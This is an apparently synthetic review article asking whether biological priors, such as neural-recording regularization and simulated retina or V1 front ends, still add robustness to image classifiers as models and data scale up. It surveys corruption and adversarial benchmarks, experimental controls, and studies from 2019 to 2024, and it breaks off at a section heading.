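# Do biological priors still add robustness to large pretrained vision models?

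## What a biological prior is and how its contribution to robustness is measured

A biological prior is a constraint, taken from biological vision, on an image classifier's architecture, training signal or training schedule. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units and learn the strength of each connection from labelled examples. These networks do very well on clean photographs but lose much of their accuracy when the picture is noisy, when it is a drawing, or when an attacker has slightly changed its pixels. People handle such pictures far better, and the idea behind a biological prior is that a network that borrows something from human or primate vision may also gain some of its robustness.

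Another way to make networks more robust is to train them on far more images. A network trained on hundreds of millions of images may have already learned what the prior would have supplied, or it may still lack it. Finding out which takes care, because "robustness" covers several different measurements and because the easiest comparison, between a small network with the prior and a large one without it, does not answer the question.

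### Networks and the visual pathway

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the image. Each filter covers a few neighbouring pixels and uses the same weights at every position, so when an object moves, the response moves with it. Later layers combine these local responses over wider and wider regions. Studies throughout the literature use two CNNs for comparison: AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and ResNet-50, a fifty-layer design from 2015.

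*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which has much less built in. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, adds a learned code for the patch's position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every patch. It takes the dot product of one patch's query with every patch's key, rescales the results so that they are positive and sum to one, and uses them as weights in an average of the values. Each patch's vector can therefore include information from any other patch from the first layer on. At first the position codes carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn that from data.

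It needs a lot of data to do so. ImageNet, the standard training set, holds 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also used ImageNet-21k, a superset of 14 million images, and JFT, an in-house Google collection of 303 million. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With the larger sets, they caught up and then overtook them. On random subsets of JFT, one small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 at 9 million images and better at 90 million. Web-scale pretraining means training a model on hundreds of millions of images or more, often with their captions, before adapting it to a task. CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, is the usual example.

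In primates, the retina's output cells respond to local contrast, and their signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. Each V1 cell covers a small part of the visual field. *IRIS* (2026) recounts that many of the "simple cells" there behave like Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that fade out at the edges and respond best to one orientation and one stripe spacing. Processing continues through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where cells respond to whole objects despite changes in size and position. A CNN also goes from small local filters to larger combinations, but the resemblance is loose. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out that a CNN's units keep very little of the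 dynamics and connectivity of real neurons.

### Four kinds of prior

Architectural front ends build the biological prior into the network's structure. A fixed or lightly trained module converts the image into simulated responses of the retina, LGN or V1 and passes them to an ordinary trainable network, the back end. The best-known example is VOneNet, which attaches a simulated V1 to a CNN.

Neural regularization changes a network's training objective but not its architecture. Training minimises the classification loss plus a second loss, weighted by λ, that grows as the network's internal representations diverge from brain responses to the same images. Those responses may be recorded directly or predicted by a model.

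A developmental schedule starts training on degraded images and gradually makes them clearer. This mimics infants' sight, which is blurry at first, with weak colour and contrast, and sharpens as they grow.

Researchers also train networks to match human judgments, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out, or which parts of a picture matter for recognising it. This is biological only in a loose sense, because a judgment records what a person decided but not how the visual system got there, and it can carry knowledge that came from language or schooling. ImageNet's labels are human judgments too, and nobody calls training on them a biological prior. A real gain from this kind of training may therefore still be poor evidence that copying biology helps.

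### Corruptions and natural shifts

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the oldest of the standard tests. It applies 15 corruptions, which are kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Networks under test are not supposed to have trained on these corruptions. For each corruption, the score is the sum of the model's error rates at the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 scores, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

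ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so that result may not reflect greater robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first to measure how much a model deteriorates under corruption. On this measure, robustness had, if anything, declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet. The two measures can rank a prior differently. For example, a network whose error rises from 40% to 50% under corruption deteriorates less than one whose error rises from 20% to 45%, but the second is still right more often.

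In a natural distribution shift, no attacker designed the change and, in these test sets, no algorithm applied it. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected ImageNet-R for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, toys, embroideries and cartoons. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those categories and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch has over 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet categories, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).

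Both sets test something different when a network has been pretrained on web-scale data. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out drawings and paintings, so renditions are new to a network trained only on ImageNet, but they are common on the web. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this issue about a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, and declined to credit its better score to pretraining as such. A prior that helps a small network with sketches supplies something missing from its training data, but a web-trained network may already have seen sketches.

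ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 categories. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers ran a pretrained ResNet-50 on candidate images and kept only those it misclassified with high confidence. ResNet-50's accuracy on the dataset is therefore near zero, and a modified ResNet-50 could score slightly higher merely by making different mistakes. Wichmann and Geirhos object to the dataset's official name, "Natural Adversarial Examples", because the pictures are hard but have nothing to do with adversarial attack.

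These tests agree only weakly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models' resistance to corruptions and to attacks with their effective robustness on ImageNet-R, meaning accuracy beyond what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts. The correlations were 0.35 for corruptions and 0.30 for attacks. A method can still help on more than one test. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding artificial distortions to the training images improved results on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, though none of their methods helped on every shift they tried.

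### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is a correctly classified image x plus a perturbation δ that makes the network misclassify it, with the size of the perturbation limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the most common limit, ℓ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. With ε at 1% of the brightness range, Wichmann and Geirhos got a standard ResNet-50 to label a picture of bananas a crocodile. They conjecture that no perturbation of that size would fool a person in the same way. Corruption tests measure a classifier's average performance on images damaged in ways chosen without regard to that classifier, while an adversarial attack searches for the worst case for one particular network.

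The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the size limit if it falls outside, and repeats. Adversarial training, the main reliable defence, runs such an attack during training and updates the weights on the attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) explains why this is a sound way to minimise the worst-case loss.

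PGD can fail if, for example, its step size is badly chosen, and the network then appears robust even if it isn't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other types of attack, one of which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

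An attack can also be too strong to show whether a prior helps. If it reduces a network's accuracy to nearly zero both with and without the prior, the measured gain is nearly zero too, even if the prior would help against a weaker attack. This is a problem for models without adversarial training, which are easily fooled. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* therefore used a perturbation limit of 0.5/255, whereas the customary limit on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, is 8/255.

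### Likeness to human behaviour

Shape bias is measured with images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to make 1,280 such images, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and to networks. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, ignoring all others. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Training the same architecture on a version of ImageNet repainted in random artistic styles, which involved no biology, raised its score to 81%.

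Shape bias has since drawn serious criticism. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one which recognises 80% and 20%. A rising score may mean only that the network has become worse at textures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of setting shape against texture. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, and 28% when they scrambled local shape by shuffling small patches; people kept 76% under the same shuffling. Shape bias therefore measures which cue determines a network's answer when the two conflict, but not how much the network depends on either cue in ordinary pictures, and it cannot replace a robustness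 test.

Error consistency is a stricter comparison, since it concerns individual images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, count how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and correct for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one means identical patterns of error. On cue-conflict images and line drawings, κ between sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs and people was close to zero. CORnet-S, a recurrent network then regarded as the best model of the primate object-recognition pathway, behaved much like a plain ResNet-50.

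Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) caution in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy, whatever their strategies. Estimates of κ are also noisy. At 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. That gap held up in their reanalysis, but many published differences between networks were not significant.

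Brain alignment is another separate quantity, which measures how well a network's internal responses predict or resemble recorded neural responses. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 measures of similarity to brains or behaviour across 80 models and found that the measures had an average correlation of only 0.198. A prior could easily make a network's internal responses more brain-like without making its errors more human-like.

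### Marginal gain and interaction

Let R be the score on any one of these tests, with higher meaning better. The marginal gain of a prior at a given scale is

gain(scale) = R(prior, scale) − R(no prior, scale)

and the interaction between the prior and scale is

interaction = gain(large) − gain(small).

Four scores go into the interaction, and all four are necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network scores 30% without the prior and 45% with it, and that a large network scores 40% without it. The gain at small scale is 15 points. What happens at large scale depends entirely on the remaining score:

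| Outcome | Large network with the prior | Gain at large scale | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain persists | 55% | 15 | 0 |
| The gain shrinks | 45% | 5 | −10 |
| The gain vanishes | 40% | 0 | −15 |
| The gain reverses | 35% | −5 | −20 |

In every row, the small network with the prior (45%) beats the large one without it (40%). This five-point lead is the 15 points the prior adds at small scale minus the 10 points that scale adds without the prior. The lead may matter a great deal to someone who can only run the small network, but it doesn't show whether the prior would help the large network, because the comparison doesn't include a large network with the prior.

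Whether a prior seems to help large networks less can also depend on whether its gain is measured in absolute or relative terms. If a prior cuts a small network's error from 60% to 50% and a large network's from 12% to 10%, the gain shrinks from ten percentage points to two, but the prior removes one-sixth of the errors in both cases. Comparisons across scale usually change several things at once. A web-pretrained transformer differs from an ImageNet-trained CNN in architecture, size, number of training images and often the use of captions, any of which might make the prior redundant.

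Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran the right kind of comparison, although they measured accuracy after transfer to other datasets and the prior was ordinary convolution. They trained plain transformers and hybrids, which put a CNN in front of the transformer, at several sizes on JFT. The hybrids were slightly better at small computing budgets, but the difference vanished for larger models. Some attention heads in the early layers of the plain transformers attended only to nearby patches. This was less pronounced in the hybrids, so the plain transformers had perhaps learned part of what the CNN supplied. Whether a simulated V1's benefit on a robustness test would also vanish in larger models has to be tested.

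### The controls a fair test needs

A model with a biological prior must be compared with a baseline that had the same data and compute. Neural regularization often brings extra images along with the recordings, a biological front end adds processing, and a developmental schedule adds blurred pictures, which are a form of data augmentation. Augmentation alone can improve robustness substantially. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2% by combining two non-biological augmentation methods.

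Clean accuracy should also match, or the analysis should correct for any difference, for the reasons given in the discussion of relative mCE and the limits on κ.

A third control replaces the biology with something similar but meaningless. For neural regularization, the recordings can be shuffled so that each image is paired with the brain's response to a different one. For a front end, random filters or a plain blur can replace the V1 cells, and for a developmental schedule, the same degraded images can be shown in random order. If the gain survives the substitution, something other than the biology produced it, and noise or smoothing is a likely cause.

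Claims about adversarial robustness need attacks adapted to the defence. Otherwise a defence can appear to work through gradient masking, which leaves the network as fragile as before but makes the gradients that PGD follows unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks to break thirteen published defences, most of whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests, and concluded that no automatic procedure can replace designing an attack for each defence.

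Robustness scores for front ends deserve particular suspicion. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a non-biological image denoiser in front of standard classifiers, including transformers. Randomly switching between three such models, built on adversarially trained classifiers, gave 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adapted attack. Scores can also mislead for defences motivated by human vision. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a multi-resolution defence that was justified partly by appeal to human vision and whose adversarial perturbations looked meaningful to people. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% under AutoAttack to 11% under an attack adapted to it.

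## Training networks to match neural recordings, 2019–2024

Neural regularization needs brain responses clean enough to learn from, a way to compare them with a network whose units do not correspond to particular neurons, and a penalty for the differences. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) supplied all three in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, using recordings from mice, and most later studies vary their method.

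### Mouse cortex as a training target

The mice were awake, with their heads fixed, and could run on a treadmill. Two-photon imaging, a microscopy method that tracks neural activity through fluorescence, recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. Mice see less well than primates, but genetic tools make recordings on this scale possible in mice. In each experiment, the animal viewed 5,100 grayscale ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels, for half a second each. A hundred of the pictures appeared ten times and the rest once.

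The repeated pictures show how reliable each neuron is. Li and colleagues multiplied the responses of neuron a by

w_a = σ_a / η_a

where σ_a² is the variance of the neuron's average response from one picture to another, and η_a² is the average variance of its responses to the same picture. A neuron that responds erratically to the same picture therefore counts for little.

Most pictures had only one recorded response, and a single response is very noisy. Li and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer CNN to predict every neuron's response from the picture and the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed. They then used the predictions in place of the recordings. The predictions contain no random variation from trial to trial, and the extra inputs help separate the effects of movement from those of the picture.

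The next step was to compare pictures with one another. For each picture, they subtracted the average population response from the predicted one and scaled the result to length one, which gives a vector e. The similarity of pictures i and j is the dot product

S_ij = e_i · e_j

which is 1 if the two response patterns are the same apart from their strength, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On the repeated pictures, similarities from the predictive model had a correlation of 0.73 with those from the averaged recordings, while similarities from single trials managed only 0.39. The final target was a table of similarities among the 5,000 pictures shown once, averaged over eight scans.

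The classifier, a ResNet-18, has its own similarities, which Li and colleagues computed in the same way from its features at five layers and combined with learned weights. The training loss for a pair of pictures was

L = L_task + α [arctanh(S_ij^CNN) − arctanh(S_ij^neural)]²

where L_task is the classification loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1. A network similarity of 0.8 where the target is 0.9 costs about fourteen times as much as a similarity of 0 where the target is 0.1, so the penalty is strictest about pictures to which the cortex responds almost identically.

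The two parts of the loss used different images. At each step, the network classified a batch of grayscale CIFAR-10 images and then processed pairs of the images the mice had viewed, which roughly doubled the training time. The learned weights usually became concentrated on a single early layer.

Li and colleagues matched similarities rather than adding a linear readout to predict each neuron's response from the network's features. They argued that matching similarities is a tighter constraint, because a flexible readout can predict the responses correctly even when the features are organised quite differently. Several later studies still used readouts.

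At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the regularized network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty, though its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower. A ResNet-34 on grayscale CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. To measure robustness to attacks, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label for each image and took the median size over 1,000 images. They measured size under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A larger median means a more robust network.

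| Similarities used as the target | Median ℓ∞ perturbation | Median ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Features of VGG-19, an ImageNet-trained CNN | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Random similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Predicted mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Mouse V1 was the best target on both measures, but random similarities produced half of the ℓ2 gain and slightly more than half of the ℓ∞ gain. The gains are also small in absolute terms. Li and colleagues report a corresponding ℓ∞ figure of 0.029 for an adversarially trained network, more than eight times that of the mouse-regularized one. They point out that adversarial training requires a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation it trains on, and suggest combining the two methods.

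The paper's argument against gradient masking is shaky. It reports that, in supplementary tests with more attacks, those limiting the number of changed pixels worked equally well on all the models, and concludes that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the other gains. However, the caption to the same results lists robustness to these attacks among the measures that improved. The wide range of attacks tested is better evidence against masking, as it includes some that follow the decision boundary instead of simply climbing the loss.

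### Recordings from monkeys

Federer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, trained networks to match similarities in recordings from monkey V1. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer*, report that this modestly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, to at most 49.5%, and made the networks more tolerant of wrong labels in the training set. Accounts differ on whether the 2019 study tested adversarial attacks. Pirlot and colleagues write that it did not, while Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*, credit it with a brain-like response to adversarial noise. Pirlot's account is probably more reliable, because two of the 2019 researchers also worked on that paper,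 so the 2019 study should not count as evidence of adversarial robustness.

Pirlot and colleagues had three objections to matching similarities. The method forces a whole network layer to resemble the hundred or so neurons that an electrode array happens to reach, and those neurons cover only part of the visual field. It also cannot capture strongly nonlinear relationships between brain and network, and it gives noisy neurons as much weight as reliable ones (Li and colleagues had dealt with this last problem by weighting). Their alternative, deep canonical correlation analysis, passes the layer's activity through one small network and the recordings through another. Each small network produces ten values per picture, and training makes the corresponding values correlate as strongly as possible. The combined loss is

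L = λ L_DCCA + (1 − λ) L_CE

where L_DCCA falls as the correlations rise and L_CE is the classification loss.

The recordings came from three anaesthetised monkeys over ten sessions, with about 100 V1 neurons per session and 956 images, some of them simple gratings. The classifier was CORnet-Z, a small CNN with four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the penalty acted on its V1 stage. With λ at 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%. The regularized networks also resisted weak and moderate attacks better, but Pirlot and colleagues tested only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in a single step. Guo and colleagues call FGSM attacks quite weak and prone to gradient masking, so these results are limited evidence of adversarial robustness.

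Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, tested common corruptions. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques viewing about 24,000 grayscale ImageNet pictures. Like Li and colleagues, they first trained a model of the neurons, and then used it to generate responses to every training image of grayscale Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 categories. A VGG-19 network learned to classify these images and, through a readout attached to an early layer, to predict the generated responses. The loss was

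L = L_class / σ_c² + L_neural / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

Training adjusts the two σ values along with the network's weights. A large σ reduces the influence of its task. Without the logarithms, training could remove the influence of both tasks by increasing the σ values without limit.

Training included only clean images. The co-trained network did better than the baseline on 9 of 14 test corruptions, mainly kinds of noise, blur and digital damage, but not on the weather group. Co-trained networks that predicted the V1 responses better were also more robust, even after Safarani and colleagues allowed for differences in clean accuracy.

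They also tested whether robustness can pass from one network to another through responses to clean images alone. They trained a network on the corruptions themselves, so that its early layers became robust, and fitted a readout from those layers to the V1 data. A second network then learned to classify clean images while predicting the readout's output for them. It became almost as robust as the first network on most corruptions, though it never trained on corrupted images. The method can therefore transfer robustness, but that robustness need not come from a brain, since here it came from ordinary data augmentation.

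All these recordings came from V1, but recognition of whole objects depends on later areas. A study by Dapello, Kar, Schrimpf and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and published in 2023, used recordings from one of these, the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). According to Guo and colleagues, it penalised differences in centered kernel alignment, which compares two systems by the similarities each assigns to the same set of images, and improved resistance to attacks that use the network's own gradients. It also made the network's pattern of errors more like people's. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) likewise credits the study with both gains. It is unusual among these studies in linking a neural penalty to behavioural alignment as well as adversarial robustness. However, IT may not be an ideal target for attack resistance, since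 *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) raises the possibility that adversarial training already makes networks as robust as IT.

### Recordings from people

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared early and late visual areas. They used public functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which estimate neural activity from changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing very many neurons. Their main results come from one person's responses to 8,859 photographs. For each of seven areas, starting with V1, they trained a ResNet-18 to predict the area's response to a new picture. The V1 response consisted of 1,084 values.

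Shao and colleagues then trained a second ResNet-18 to classify ImageNet pictures while predicting one brain area's responses from the network's last layer of features. The pictures came from 50 categories chosen to resemble the photographs in the scanning experiment. The team removed the prediction branch before attacking the classifier.

Under PGD attacks, all seven brain-guided networks kept more of their accuracy than the controls did, and guidance from later areas generally helped more. V1 and V2 gave about the same gain, V4 gave more, and the temporal-occipital area (TO) gave the most. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, on CIFAR-100 (with smaller gains), and for a captioning system built on the same features. Scans of three other people produced a similar order.

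This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks for the idea that the brain builds up robustness stage by stage. TO is a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study in connection with object recognition. Its scans also had the least noise and its prediction model was the most accurate, so signal quality may explain its lead, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. They also divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. Like relative mCE, that ratio can improve merely because clean accuracy is lower.

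Brain guidance also increased shape bias, especially when it came from the later areas. Shao and colleagues compared these networks with others trained with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that made their outputs similarly smooth. Weight decay raised shape bias less, and the brain-guided networks better resisted adversarial images made to fool a standard network. Smoothness alone therefore does not explain their results, although a higher shape bias could still partly reflect worse recognition of textures.

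Guo and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. EEG is far cheaper than implanted electrodes but measures the combined activity of large populations of neurons. Their data came from ten people viewing 16,540 photographs in 1,654 categories. From these recordings, the researchers kept 17 electrodes over the back of the head and 100 time points per photograph. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it to both classify the photographs and predict the EEG, weighting the two losses as Safarani and colleagues did. They trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 EEG-branch designs, ten people and three random starts.

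The gain was the difference in accuracy under attack between the co-trained network and an ordinary ResNet-50, averaged over a range of fairly strong attacks. The gain depended heavily on where the EEG branch joined the classifier. Under an ℓ2 version of PGD, a simple branch connected to only the last block of layers gave a gain of 1.9 percentage points, and a branch connected to the last two blocks gave 8.0. The second design gained 4.4 points under ℓ∞ PGD and 7.6 under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest image change that causes an error.

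Across the 720 networks, those that predicted the EEG better also gained more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The link was strongest for activity about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. But the networks also differed in design, so a branch that reached more of the classifier's layers could have improved both EEG prediction and robustness without one causing the other.

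### What the recordings contribute

As a control, networks can be trained on shuffled recordings, which keeps the second task, extra images and computing time that a neural penalty adds, as well as the overall statistics of the neural activity. Studies using this control report conflicting results.

| Study | Recordings | Classifier and images | Reported gain | Result with shuffled or mismatched targets |
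|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons per scan | ResNet-18, grayscale CIFAR-10; ResNet-34, grayscale CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise, attacks | Part of the gain |
| Federer and colleagues | Monkey V1, about 100 neurons per session | VGG, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, tolerance of wrong labels | Statistics of the recordings seemed to drive the accuracy gain |
| Safarani and colleagues | Macaque V1, 458 neurons | VGG-19, grayscale Tiny ImageNet | 9 of 14 corruptions | No benefit |
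| Pirlot and colleagues | Monkey V1, about 100 neurons per session | CORnet-Z, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, FGSM attacks | Almost the same accuracy, less resistance to attacks |
| Shao and colleagues | Human fMRI, seven areas | ResNet-18, 50 ImageNet categories | Several attacks | About as vulnerable as the plain network |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG, 17 electrodes | Pretrained ResNet-50, 1,654 categories of photographs | PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks | Some gain, less than with real EEG |

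Using real recordings seems to matter little for clean accuracy. Pirlot and colleagues' best network with shuffled data came within 0.4 percentage points of their best with real data, and even random numbers from a normal distribution helped almost as much. Real recordings gave better adversarial robustness than shuffled ones in every study in the table that compared the two, though the margin varies a good deal. At high attack strengths, Pirlot and colleagues' random numbers gave better robustness than the real recordings.

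Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, warn that shuffled targets sometimes reproduce much of the benefit attributed to neural data. They cite the EEG study, as "Guo et al., 2025", which appeared in a 2025 volume of workshop papers. It covers one kind of recording, one classifier architecture and only adversarial attacks. Its introduction describes the gains from shuffled EEG as similar to those from real EEG, but its results section reports some gain from the shuffled and random versions and the highest gain from the real one. The study therefore supports caution in interpreting gains, but it doesn't show that real recordings are worthless.

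When the penalty is on similarities, shuffled targets could plausibly help by pushing the network to spread pictures evenly. Five thousand pictures form about 12 million pairs, far too many for a small network to memorise if their similarities are arbitrary, so the best it can do is give every pair roughly the same, average similarity. Spreading pictures evenly might well make the network less sensitive to small changes.

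A readout that predicts the responses directly can learn to output the average response to every picture, leaving the classifier's features mostly unchanged. This would explain why shuffling removed the benefit in the studies by Safarani and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues. It doesn't explain why shuffled EEG still helped, unless the ResNet-50, trained for 200 epochs on fewer than 15,000 pictures, partly memorised the arbitrary pairings of pictures and EEG.

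When Li and colleagues used similarities from the raw recordings, the large improvement under noise disappeared. They reasonably attributed this to noise in the data, but it also means that the successful target was the output of a small CNN fitted to neural recordings, so some of the benefit could come from how such a CNN processes images in general. Shao and colleagues tested this possibility for their own method by using a prediction model with random weights as the target. The resulting network was about as vulnerable as the plain one, so at least in their setting, the benefit depended on what the prediction model had learned from neural data.

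For mouse V1, a simpler substitute works. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, repeated Li and colleagues' procedure and compared the predicted V1 similarities with similarities computed directly from the pictures' pixels. The correlation was 0.83. They then replaced the neural target with one based on pixels alone:

- 1 if the pixel similarity is above a threshold, typically 0.8
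- −1 if it is below minus the threshold
- 0 otherwise

In effect, the network learns to represent nearly identical pictures in the same way and to keep all others apart. This made a ResNet-18 about as robust to Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack as the neural target did. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image and moves towards the original using only the classifier's decisions. Resistance to FGSM adversarial images generated using another network also improved. As few as 100 pictures gave a useful gain.

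The threshold matters because without it, pixel similarities gave some protection against noise and the Boundary Attack but not against the FGSM images. Thresholding pushes the targets to extremes, and the V1 similarities also span a wider range than the unmodified pixel similarities, so their wider range may partly explain why the mouse data were useful.

Attias and colleagues also found that their networks rely more on coarse patterns of light and dark than on fine detail, and they cite a 2023 follow-up to the mouse study that found the same in neurally regularized networks. Much of the energy in random noise is in fine detail, so a network that largely ignores such detail will do better on noisy pictures, however it learned to do so. The pixel-trained networks improved most on corruptions of this kind. Neither the neural nor the pixel targets helped against SimBA, an attack that changes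 one component of an image at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence.

This is strong evidence that pixel similarities could replace the mouse recordings in the black-box attacks and noise tests where Attias and colleagues compared the two. They did not run attacks that use the regularized network's own gradients, which Li and colleagues had included. The result also does not carry over to later brain areas, whose responses should depend much less on pixel similarity. A comparable test for IT or the human areas would replace the recordings with similarities from an ordinary network's later layers. Li and colleagues' VGG control was a similar test for V1, and it recovered only part of the gain.

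### The largest networks tested

The largest network with a reported robustness gain in this line of work is Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50. It was pretrained on ImageNet, which is also the largest dataset behind any of the gains, although the co-training used fewer than 15,000 pictures. Some of their designs included a transformer, but only in the branch that predicted the EEG; the classifier was always a CNN. In another EEG study, published in 2026, Lu, Wang and Golomb used CORnet-S, also pretrained on ImageNet. According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier version of that study tested robustness only with FGSM.

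Pirlot and colleagues came closest to measuring whether the benefit depends on network size, but only for clean accuracy. Their method added 4.9 percentage points on CORnet-Z. On ResNet-50, which scored 68.14% without it, the best setting added only 0.47 points, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy. The method therefore removed about 9% of CORnet-Z's errors but only about 1.5% of ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 also had a different training schedule and extra data augmentation, so its size may not explain the smaller gain. They did not report whether the gain under attack shrank too.

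Theory can partly answer how much neural recordings should help as ordinary training data grow. In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (2026), Pitkow, one of the researchers on the original mouse study, analyses a simplified case in which both the correct answers and the neural responses are noisy linear functions of the same hidden variables, and derives how many extra labelled examples a set of recordings is worth. This number depends on the noise in each source, the number of hidden variables, the amount of brain data, and how closely the brain's responses align with the task. He also identifies conditions under which recordings can substantially improve robustness by teaching a model which variations to ignore. Because the analysis is linear, it cannot show whether a large transformer has already learned to ignore those variations from its own data.

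Ying and colleagues later fitted far larger models, with up to 104 billion parameters, to fMRI recordings. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Their aim was to predict brain activity, not to make image classification more robust.

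## Simulated retina and V1 at the front of convolutional networks, 2020–2025

Architectural front ends are based on published measurements of cells in the early visual system, so training doesn't require brain recordings or a second loss. Researchers can also remove one simulated cell type at a time and see which kind of robustness changes, which is hard to do with a penalty on a whole layer's representations.

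### How the VOneBlock works

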